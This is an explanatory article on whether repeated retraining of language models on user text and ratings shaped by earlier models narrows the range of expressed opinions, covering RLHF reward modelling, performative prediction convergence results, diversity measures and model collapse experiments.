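# Repeated retraining on model-influenced feedback and the range of opinions people express

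## What is the feedback loop, and what would count as narrowing?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what should come next. Each new version learns from text people have written and from their ratings of earlier models' answers. As more people use these models, more of the writers and raters have already read a model's answers. A model's influence on its users can therefore end up in its successor's training data, and the successor then influences users again. Some researchers suspect that this feedback loop shrinks the range of opinions people express. How far the loop operates in current products is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because variety in what models write, in what people say and in what people believe can each change independently.

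### Training a language model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they collect a very large amount of text from websites, books and forums and adjust the model until it predicts each next fragment well. A pretrained model can continue a passage in almost any way found in its data, including with unpopular opinions, but it does not consistently answer questions helpfully.

To instil that habit, developers collect preference data, which are records of which of several model answers a person chose or rated higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual form: an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Nobody can rate every possible answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people will rate an answer. It gives each answer a score, r. Under the most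 common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers usually fit one reward model for everybody, so each response gets a single score even when raters disagree about values.

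In the last step, developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The strength of this penalty strongly affects how varied the answers are. In Halpern and colleagues' idealized case, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores are one point apart, so that 73% of raters prefer the first. At β = 1, the model gives the first answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 3, it gives the first answer 95% of the time, leaving 5% for the answer that 27% of raters preferred. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

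### Once round the loop

Exposure means contact with a model's outputs before a person gives their next rating or writes their next text. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether their city should charge cars to enter the centre, and read an answer that mentions some positions and omits others.

The person's later actions can enter the next model's training data in two ways. They may write a post on a neighbourhood forum that borrows an argument from the answer, and developers may later include that post in the pretraining text. Or the chatbot may show the person two answers and ask which is better, and developers add their choice to the preference data. Developers then train the next version on the data they have collected and release it, and another resident asks it about the cars. Each such cycle is a retraining round.

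The paths differ in whether people can introduce new positions. Someone writing a forum post can include a position that the chatbot never mentioned, but raters only choose among answers that a model has already written. If a position is missing from all of those answers, it cannot win a comparison, however many raters hold it.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put the text path into equations. In each round an author keeps part of their old style and moves toward a mixture of the style they prefer and the model's style. The model keeps part of its own old style and takes the rest from a weighted average of what the authors now write. If every author gives the model the same weight λ, author i settles at

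(1 − λ)rᵢ + λq

where rᵢ is now the author's preferred style and q is the model's. Subtract one author from another and q drops out. The gap between them is 1 − λ times the gap between their preferences, whether or not anybody retrains the model. In this set-up shared exposure does the narrowing, and retraining only moves the point toward which everyone drifts. The equations concern style, and opinions may behave differently. Still, they are a warning against reading every fall in variety among a chatbot's users as the work of a loop, since a model that never changed could produce one too.

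A feedback loop can add false confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) traces this to double counting. Users treat the chatbot as an outside source, although it has already learned from them and from people like them. Developers treat ratings as independent evidence, although the raters have already seen the chatbot's output. Confidence can then grow on both sides without any new information. Qiu and colleagues fear that this will end in lock-in, in which one position dominates and the loop keeps it dominant.

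### Output, expression and belief

Model output is the easiest to measure, since anyone can put the same question to a model a hundred times. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) repeatedly asked models to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and they named Einstein most often. Asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. The trend over time may be more encouraging. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) broke the answers of 27 models on 155 topics into 70 million separate claims. They found that variety had risen substantially over three years, though every system was still less varied than a baseline built from the top 40 Google results.

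Neither study measured people. A model that names only Einstein may leave its users' acquaintance with physicists exactly where it was.

On the human side, expressed opinion is what a person writes, says or rates, and it may differ from what the person privately believes. Social scientists have two well-known accounts of why the two differ. The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out to explain why, in the 1965 West German election, the two main parties ran level in voters' intentions while expectations of who would win swung sharply (AURA Lab, *Spiral of Silence*). Her theory, the spiral of silence, holds that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it fall silent. The economist Timur Kuran studied people who go further and voice a view they do not hold. *Sparks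 and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls this preference falsification, and defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In Kuran's model, people weigh the social rewards of a public stance against the discomfort of betraying their own view. A government that almost everyone dislikes can therefore look secure until a small shock makes dissent safe, which is how Kuran explains why the Iranian Revolution came as a surprise.

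*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) provides recent evidence of a gap between the opinions people hold and those they express online. The study drew on 439 survey responses from members of twelve political communities on the discussion site Reddit. Participants who believed their opinion was in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time. They were also less likely to upvote posts that shared minority opinions, so their silence affected ratings as well as text. In r/politics, a large community for US political news, 74.4% of the shared content leaned liberal, compared with 58.6% of active members. A developer who collected that text would get a skewed picture of the members' views even if no chatbot had influenced it. Fear of isolation should affect clicks in a private chat window less than public posts, since earlier research suggests that anonymity weakens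 the spiral of silence.

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that they may not reflect settled beliefs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite the political scientist Philip Converse's classic finding that people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In one of two rating datasets they examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. If ratings converge after exposure, the raters may have changed their minds, or they may have had no firm view and relied on whatever they were shown. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments of plain quality rest on stable preferences.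 The doubt is greatest for questions of value, where a loss of variety would matter most.

### Measuring variety

Narrowing means a fall in the number of distinct positions people express, or in the share held by the rarer ones. Return to the city and its cars, and let 100 residents each state one of five positions:

1. remove all private cars from the centre (2 people)
2. charge cars to enter (30)
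3. keep the present rules (40)
4. loosen them (20)
5. lift every restriction (8)

Some rounds later, the residents answer again. Now 55 would keep the rules, 30 would charge, 14 would loosen, one would lift every restriction, and nobody would remove all cars.

The simplest measure is the number of positions held, which drops from five to four. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such measures, notes that a count doesn't distinguish between rare and common types, so it doesn't change when position 5 falls from eight people to one. The combined share of the two rarest positions does reflect that change, falling from 10% to 1%, but it isn't affected by shifts among the other three.

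Shannon entropy uses the whole distribution. With pᵢ as the share of people at position i, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Shannon entropy, H, is zero when everyone agrees and greatest when all positions have equal support. In the city it falls from 1.33 to 1.01, but most readers will find these values hard to interpret because the scale is logarithmic. The exponential, e^H, gives the effective number of positions, which is how many equally popular positions would show the same variety. The city goes from about 3.8 effective positions to 2.7. Benatti, de Arruda and colleagues (2019) apply this measure to simulated opinions in *Opinion Diversity and Social Bubbles in Adaptive Sznajd Networks*, where full agreement gives 1 and two equal camps give 2. Wright and colleagues use it for model output, partly because a score twice as high means twice the variety.

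Even the effective number can fall only slightly when a rare position disappears. If the two people who wanted to remove all cars had joined the largest group, and nobody else had moved, it would have fallen only from 3.8 to 3.5. This matters here because model collapse, the decay of models trained repeatedly on model output, tends to remove rare content first. It is safer to report the count and share of rare positions as well.

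All of these figures also depend on what researchers count as one position and how many people they sample. A survey that offered only "more restrictions" and "fewer restrictions" could not have separately recorded the loss of the car-free centre position. A random sample of 100 people will miss a view held by one person in 500 about four times in five.

### Why polarization can go along with narrowing

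Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a common measure of how far apart opinions are, and it behaves differently from the other measures. Suppose the residents had instead argued until 50 wanted no private cars and 50 wanted no restrictions. The table compares this outcome with the other two, with the positions numbered 1 to 5 to calculate the variance.

| | At the start | After convergence | After a split to the extremes |
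|---|---|---|---|
| People at positions 1 to 5 | 2, 30, 40, 20, 8 | 0, 30, 55, 14, 1 | 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 |
| Positions expressed | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the two positions rarest at the start | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| Effective number of positions | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Variance | 0.90 | 0.46 | 4.00 |

The split raises variance to the highest value the scale allows but leaves fewer positions occupied than convergence did. Someone who measured only variance, or only the two positions that were rare at the start, would conclude that opinion had become more diverse, the latter because in this case the middle emptied.

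Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, separate nine senses of the word. One is dispersion, which variance captures. Another is coverage, or how much of the range of possible opinion anyone occupies, and in that sense a polarized society is one with little diversity. Variance can mislead because it falls when people cluster more tightly into camps, as *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) points out. For example, suppose a seven-point scale has 25 people at each of 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the groups at 1 and 3 merge at 2, and those at 5 and 7 merge at 6, variance drops from 5 to 4 even though four groups have become two blocs. A review of the field, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), doubts that any single number will ever be an adequate measure of polarization and recommends that researchers state which aspect they measure.

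### When narrowing does harm

A fall in any of these numbers is not necessarily bad. If 30 people in 100 believe that antibiotics cure colds and then learn that they don't, the effective number of positions falls from 1.8 to 1 because people have corrected a mistake. Thejaswi and colleagues similarly accept that shared conventions in writing reduce errors and help readers. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often the useful one, but they worry about questions with many valid answers, where a widely used model keeps directing attention to the same few. Their case for variety draws on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino, who argued that a mixed community can expose blind spots that a person reasoning alone would not easily detect.

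The clearest harm comes when a minority view disappears without anyone having answered it. The two residents who wanted a car-free centre may have been wrong. If they gave up the idea because a neighbour showed them what it would do to deliveries and disabled access, they learned something. But they might have stopped mentioning it only because no chatbot answer ever did, and then an option was dropped that residents had never examined. The count at position 1 is zero in both cases. Qiu and colleagues give geocentrism as an example of a false belief that a population might lock into. A population unanimous about geocentrism would have an effective number of 1, and so would one unanimous that the Earth goes round the Sun. To tell such cases apart, a researcher needs to know which arguments people met and whether those who fell silent had changed their minds.

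## Where does repeated retraining settle when predictions change behavior?

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. When a poll puts one party ahead, some voters join the likely winner and others turn out for the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a partial answer in 1954. Suppose a party's actual vote share depends on the share a pollster announces. If that dependence has no sudden jumps, the pollster can announce at least one share that will prove correct, for the same reason that a pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must cross the diagonal.

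Chatbot developers keep retraining their models rather than working out such a self-consistent model in advance. Performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, includes a theory of where repeated retraining settles. How much variety of opinion remains at that point is a separate question that depends heavily on how people respond to the model.

### The convergence theorem

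Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Their main device is the distribution map, D, which assigns to each model θ the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. Classical learning theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. Idealized retraining, or repeated risk minimization, chooses

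θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

where E stands for the average. The next model is thus the one with the lowest average loss on data that the current model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss when every candidate faces the data that the candidate itself would induce.

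The model that retraining settles on can differ from the model with the lowest error once behavior has responded, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin. For example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that frequency by 0.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 70% sees heads 74% of the time, moves to 74%, sees 74.8%, and eventually settles at the stable point of 75%, where forecast and frequency agree. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

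Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "learning", which fits a model to the data as they stand, from "steering", which moves people toward more predictable data. Plain retraining takes the latest data as given, so it does not optimize for steering. But a developer who tried several models on the public and kept the one that predicted users best could unintentionally steer them. This could narrow the range of opinions, because people with fewer distinct opinions are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data that result from deploying a stable model give no reason to change it.

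Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if three conditions hold and the first is strong enough relative to the other two:

- People's data respond gently to the model: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability one must shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The number ε is the sensitivity.
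- The loss is smooth. Its gradient ∇ℓ, the slope with respect to θ, changes by at most L times any change in the data, ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖, and by at most L times any change in the parameters, ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.
- The loss is strongly convex: ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖². It curves upward at least as sharply as a bowl of curvature γ, so it has one well-defined minimum.

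If ε < γ/L, the distance to the stable model θ* after k rounds satisfies

‖θₖ − θ*‖ ≤ (εL/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times the size of that change, and retraining on the shifted data changes the next model by at most L/γ times the size of the shift. When εL/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before. The coin forecaster's error, for instance, falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. The same paper shows that stable and optimal models lie close together when the sensitivity ε is low and the loss is strongly convex.

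Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, as when drivers crowd onto whichever road an app shows as clear. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

The conditions are also narrow. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that the two most common losses, squared loss and log loss, are not strongly convex at every data point unless the developer adds a penalty term. Language models train on a form of log loss, and their loss is not even convex in the parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that once εL/γ is even slightly above the threshold of 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding Nash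 equilibria in arbitrary games, which computer scientists believe cannot be done efficiently.

Farina and Perdomo avoid that obstacle by letting the developer pick at random among the versions trained so far. If the training method does about as well over time as the best single model would have done in hindsight, the mixture of versions is stable however people respond. In the example of the alternating outcomes, if the developer trains on all past data instead of only the latest, the predictions settle near one half while the outcomes keep flipping. The result is much more general than the original theorem, but it guarantees only that no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that came in. A model that predicts the one opinion a population has converged on fully satisfies this guarantee. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable model can have the highest possible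 performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it induces.

Retraining converges more easily when some of the data comes from people the model does not reach. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share α of the data come from a source the model does not affect, which lowers the factor in the theorem to (1 − α)εL/γ. A loop with a factor of 1.5, too high for the original theorem to guarantee convergence, would converge if 40% of the data came from outside, because the factor would then be 0.9. If the outside source drifts, the stable point drifts with it.

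### Stable signals

The original theorem covers only influence that is weak relative to the curvature of the loss. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows strong influence, at the price of assuming more about its form. One of the examples is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It gives the videos with high predictions more prominent places, so people watch them longer. If the current model predicts f(x) for video x, the average watch time is

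α f*(x) + β f(x)

Here f* is the stable signal, the part of people's responses that does not depend on the deployed model. On a video platform it might be quality. Its weight is α, and β is the weight of the model's influence (unrelated to the β in the formula for RLHF). A model trained on squared loss learns the average, so the update rule is

fₜ₊₁ = α f* + β fₜ

A prediction of α/(1 − β) times f* stays the same after retraining. Each round multiplies the distance from that value by β, so retraining converges to it whenever β lies between −1 and 1.

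If α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the model's influence outweighs quality by nine to one. The fixed point is still 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the stable signal, so retraining ends at quality itself. For example, if people would watch a video for 8 minutes on its merits and the first model predicts 2, they watch for 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 minutes. The next model predicts 2.6, and they watch for 3.14. After 22 rounds, the prediction is 7.4 minutes and less than a tenth of the initial error is left (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). This happens because the model's influence only carries forward the last prediction, while quality moves viewing time toward 8 minutes in every round. A developer who retrained twice a year would need eleven years to get this close, and the signal would have to stay constant throughout.

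The process settles at f* only because the two weights add up to 1. With β = 0.95 and α still 0.1, the fixed point is twice the signal, so the prediction for the 8-minute video settles at 16 minutes. At β = 1 there is no fixed point, and above 1 the predictions grow without limit.

Hardt describes two remedies for strong feedback. The first is regularization, a penalty δf² on large predictions, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. It divides the right-hand side of the update rule by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges to α/(1 + δ − β) times the signal whenever |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any β. The second is normalization, in which the developer rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size before each release. This works for positive feedback of any strength. Hardt tracks the angle between the predictions and the signal, and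 shows that each round multiplies the tangent of half that angle by at most β/(α + β). Progress can be slow when feedback is strong. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, reducing the tangent tenfold could take about 230 rounds.

With either remedy, the predictions end up proportional to the signal but on the wrong scale. Hardt concludes that the ranking of the alternatives is still correct, but the absolute numbers are not. The ranking is only reliable if the model influences every item equally. In Hardt's more general formula, β can vary from item to item, so the prediction for a video with a signal of 4 and β = 0.5 settles at 8, above that of a better video with a signal of 6 that the model does not affect.

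### Imitation and reinforcement

A correct ranking may be enough for a video platform, but it doesn't ensure that a range of opinions survives, since a population split 60/30/10 among three positions has the same ranking as one split 98/1.9/0.1. Whether repeated retraining narrows the range depends on how exposure to the model affects people. Two simple possibilities lead to very different outcomes, even though in both, people never exposed to the model would split 60/30/10.

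The first is imitation. With probability 1 − λ a person voices the opinion they would have held anyway, and with probability λ they repeat a position from the model, choosing each position as often as the model produces it. If P* is the unexposed distribution and Pₜ is the model's, the next model learns

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

which settles at P* for any λ below 1. (Hardt derives the same equation for training on a mixture of human and model text.) Let λ be 0.9 and let the first model be much narrower than the public, at 90/9/1. The rarest position rises from 1% to 1.9% in the first round and reaches 9.1% after 22. Here retraining widens the range, because every round brings in some of the opinions that the first model lacked. The equation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the rare views that a finite sample happens to miss.

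The outcome also depends on people copying whole positions. If opinions instead lie on a scale and each person moves a fraction λ of the way toward the model's average, the gaps between people shrink, as in the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues. The average stays the same, and at λ = 0.9 everyone ends up a tenth as far from it as before.

The second possibility is reinforcement, in which the model's leanings add to a person's own. Give each position a score such that people choose it with probability proportional to e^score. Let s be the unexposed scores and h the model's. After exposure people respond according to s + βh, so a position that the model favors gains in proportion to the model's lead. One of Hardt's corollaries covers predictions with several categories and this kind of response. Training on log loss gives

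hₜ₊₁ = s + βhₜ

which settles at s/(1 − β) when β is between 0 and 1. Applying this to opinions is an extension of the corollary and not a finding of the paper, which has no section on opinions.

At β = 0.5, the final scores are twice the unexposed ones. Doubling the scores squares the ratios between the shares, so 60:30:10 becomes 36:9:1, or about 78/20/2. The ranking stays the same, as in Hardt's other results, but the effective number of positions falls from 2.5 to 1.8 and the rarest position loses nearly four fifths of its support. The table compares outcomes for three illustrative strengths of influence. Its middle column shows a model that learned from unexposed people and was never retrained.

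| λ or β | Imitation, with retraining | Reinforcement, no retraining | Reinforcement, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 64 / 28 / 8 | 65 / 28 / 7 |
| 0.5 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 70 / 25 / 5 | 78 / 20 / 2 |
| 0.8 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 22 / 3 | 97 / 3 / 0.01 |

At β = 0.2, exposure to a model causes nearly all of the narrowing, but at β = 0.8, retraining causes most of it. Without retraining, reinforcement multiplies the scores by 1 + β, which stays below 2 when β is below 1. Retraining raises the factor to 1/(1 − β), which grows without limit as β approaches 1. At β = 0.9, which did no lasting harm on the video platform, retraining leaves one person in a thousand holding the second position and one in 60 million holding the third.

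Reinforcement is worth taking seriously because it does not require gullible users. Adding scores in this way is how a person should combine their own evidence with somebody else's, provided the two are independent. Users who overlook the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe will add the scores even though the evidence is not independent. But someone who recognizes the chatbot's answer as a summary of views they already know should give it little extra weight, and their β would be close to zero.

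### Is there an unexposed opinion to return to?

Both calculations assume that P* or s stays fixed. At the start of every round, people return to the opinions they would have held without the model, and exposure then changes them again. There is some support for a fixed signal of this kind in the case of songs. In an online music market with 12,207 participants, the experiment in *Leading the Herd astray* inverted the true popularity of songs by unknown bands. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how a superior option can recover from a small minority. Even if many people follow the crowd, others choose what is best, and their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same.

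That mechanism works only if there is an option that people can recognize as better once they try it. For some disputed questions, that option is a correct answer that people can check. But whether a city should charge cars to enter the centre is partly a matter of values, so the only stable signal on that question is the opinions people already hold.

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, suggest that many such opinions are fairly steady. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* examined 183 attitudes and behaviors in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, between 2006 and 2014. The results fitted a theory of settled dispositions somewhat better than one in which people actively update their views. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from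 short panels, while longer ones increasingly show changes after major life transitions. Stability under the ordinary influences of 2006 to 2014 is also weak evidence that opinions would stay stable if people talked with a chatbot every day. And when people have no firm view, as on the questions that Converse's respondents answered almost at random, their answers may contain little signal.

A stable signal may also not be sincere. It includes anything that shapes people's answers independently of the deployed model, such as a newspaper's slant or the fear of isolation that keeps minorities quiet on Reddit. Where retraining does return to the opinions people would have expressed without exposure to the model, those may already be narrower than what people think.

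Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, d′ = Tr(d; θ), in which people's next data d′ depend on their previous state d as well as on the model θ. Convergence then requires the stricter condition ε(1 + L/γ) < 1, where ε now bounds the sensitivity to both the previous state and the model. When L equals γ, the limit on ε falls from 1 to one half, and Brown and colleagues give an example that fails to converge for any ε above one half.

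Some kinds of memory only slow the process down. In one of their examples, people move a fixed fraction of the way toward their eventual response in each round. If that response still contains the opinions they would hold without exposure, as it does under imitation, the loop settles at the same point as it would without memory. The outcome changes when exposure alters those opinions, so that each round starts from the opinions people held at the end of the last one.

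Suppose that people split 60/30/10, that the model splits 90/9/1, and that each round permanently moves people halfway to the model's split. After one round, people are at 75/19.5/5.5. The retrained model matches that split exactly, so nobody moves again. The rarest view has lost almost half its holders, and later rounds will not bring them back because the data no longer reflect the original split. Retraining did stop the decline, however. If the developer had kept the first model, people would have continued moving until they reached 90/9/1. Brown and colleagues prove more generally that if the model stays fixed and ε is below 1, the population ends up at a distribution that depends only on the model. This is not guaranteed when ε is 1 or above.

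The range of opinions narrows further when the effect of exposure lasts. If β is 0.5 and people keep what exposure adds, each round multiplies their scores by 1.5. The leading position's share then passes 99% within five rounds, whereas it stopped at 78% when people returned to their own views. With a smaller β, the share still passes 99%, but it takes more rounds.

Real people probably fall in between, partly reverting to their earlier opinions after a conversation. Let r be the fraction by which they revert between rounds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The update becomes rs + (1 − r + β)hₜ, which settles only if r is greater than β, at r/(r − β) times the unexposed scores. With β = 0.5 and complete reversion, the split is again 78/20/2. With 60% reversion it is 98.5/1.5/0.002, and with 50% or less the narrowing never stops. So two people who sound equally influenced while using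 a chatbot can contribute to very different outcomes, depending on what they say a month later. A single round of data is not enough to distinguish them. Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of feedback from successive models, but that method relies on a fixed signal. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a population follows any fixed transition map, let alone to determine how sensitive that map is, and they recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

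## Does retraining on model-influenced text erase rare views?

The imitation equation did not account for the rare views that are lost when a finite sample misses them. Over many rounds of retraining, these losses can add up to model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and most variety later.

### How a rare view drops out

Suppose 1% of the documents on a subject express a certain view, and a developer trains a model on 100 documents picked at random from the whole set. The chance that none of the 100 expresses the view is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model that exactly copies the frequencies in its training data will give the view a probability of zero. Neither a successor trained only on this model's output nor any later model can learn the view unless someone adds outside data. With 1,000 documents, the chance of missing the view is only about 1 in 23,000.

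Even a sample of 1,000 documents does not protect the view permanently, because its frequency drifts. On average, ten documents in the sample will express the view, but a given sample may include only six. The next model would then produce the view 0.6% of the time, and the next sample would be drawn at that lower rate. The table gives the chance that the view has vanished if every model exactly copies the frequencies in its sample and learns only from its predecessor's output.

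| Documents on the subject in each round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 18% | 40% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | about 0.01% |

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process for a simplified language model that learns separately, for each context, how often each word comes next. Its result implies that the chance that two randomly drawn outputs differ falls each round, on average, to 1 − 1/n times its previous value, where n is the number of samples for the context. That chance halves in 69 rounds if n is 100 and in 693 if n is 1,000. Eventually one word has all the probability, and each word's chance of being that word equals its original share.

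Random sampling does not favor the majority. A view that starts at 1% takes over completely in about one run out of a hundred, and its share averaged across all runs stays at 1%. But the public goes through the process only once, and the view eventually disappears in 99 runs out of 100.

The relevant number in the table is the number of documents on one subject, which can be small even in an enormous collection. Seddik and colleagues point out that spreading a dataset over many contexts leaves few samples for each, so variety within a context disappears quickly. A minority view on one town's parking rules, which may appear in two documents, is therefore at far greater risk of disappearing than a minority view on a national tax, which may appear in thousands.

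The simplified model probably exaggerates that danger because it treats every context as unrelated. A real language model trained on arguments for car-free centres in other cities can produce one for a town where nobody has made it. Neural networks also rarely give a possible sentence a probability of exactly zero. Views that recur across many subjects should therefore last longer than the table suggests. Local views with no close parallel elsewhere benefit less.

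### What the collapse experiments measured

In practice, decline can be much faster than in the table. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically shows within a few generations when each training cycle includes too little fresh real data. One reason is that real models do not copy frequencies exactly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) identifies finite sampling as the main source of error, but also notes that a model may be unable to represent the true distribution and that the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. The paper calls the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

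Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which they first trained further on real Wikipedia text. They then had it continue every 64-token passage of that text with 64 tokens of its own (a token is a word or part of one), trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the procedure. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. With no original data in later rounds, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, it rose only slightly, although those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

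As the text deteriorated, later models produced more passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails. Part of the narrowing probably came from the use of beam search to generate text. Beam search keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so it discards unusual ones even when the model assigns them a reasonable probability.

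Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested such a preference for probable output directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, using image generators. They measured quality by precision (how realistic the generated images are) and diversity by recall (how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover). When each face-generating model trained only on images sampled without bias from its predecessor, both quality and diversity fell over five generations. In a parallel experiment with handwritten digits, the output was illegible by the tenth generation.

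When the researchers instead sampled images closer to the typical case, precision improved and recall fell faster. The digits stayed legible, but the models ended up producing essentially one version of each. Someone who checked only image quality would have concluded that retraining was working well. This result is more relevant to chatbots than the one with illegible digits, because developers also tune chatbots toward answers that people find good. Keeping a fixed set of real images in the training data delayed the decline, and adding enough fresh real images in every round prevented it.

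None of these experiments measured opinions. Neither did Guo and colleagues (2023), whom Seddik and colleagues cite for the finding that recursive training affects linguistic diversity. Applying such results to opinions is an inference that can fail. A model may lose many ways of phrasing a view and still express it, or become worse at writing about church towers without favoring any side of an argument. Shumailov and colleagues argue that improbable events often matter to marginalized groups, which is a good reason to worry, but they did not test whether any group's views disappeared. The experiments also did not include people who read the model's output before writing text for the next training set.

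### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the purely synthetic experiments, each round's output replaced the earlier data. Developers have little reason to do this, since the text people wrote before chatbots existed is still available. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short stories for young children, and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. Over five rounds, test loss rose when they replaced the old stories with the new ones, and stayed level or fell when they kept both. Giving the models an equally large pool of purely synthetic stories slowed the rise in loss but did not stop it, so the benefit of accumulating data did not come only from having more of it.

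For linear regression, they also proved that accumulating data limits the error. If new data replace the old, squared test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the pool in round i, and its noise adds about 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65, so the total error stays bounded no matter how many rounds there are.

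*Collapse or Thrive* (2025) later found the same contrast in two statistical estimation tasks and in the fine-tuning of language models. Accumulation kept models stable even though the share of real data in the pool shrank toward zero. But a stable pool can still lose some variance. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier calculation for normal distributions, in which the pool eventually keeps about 98% of its original variance on average if each round adds 100 samples, but only 84% if each round adds ten.

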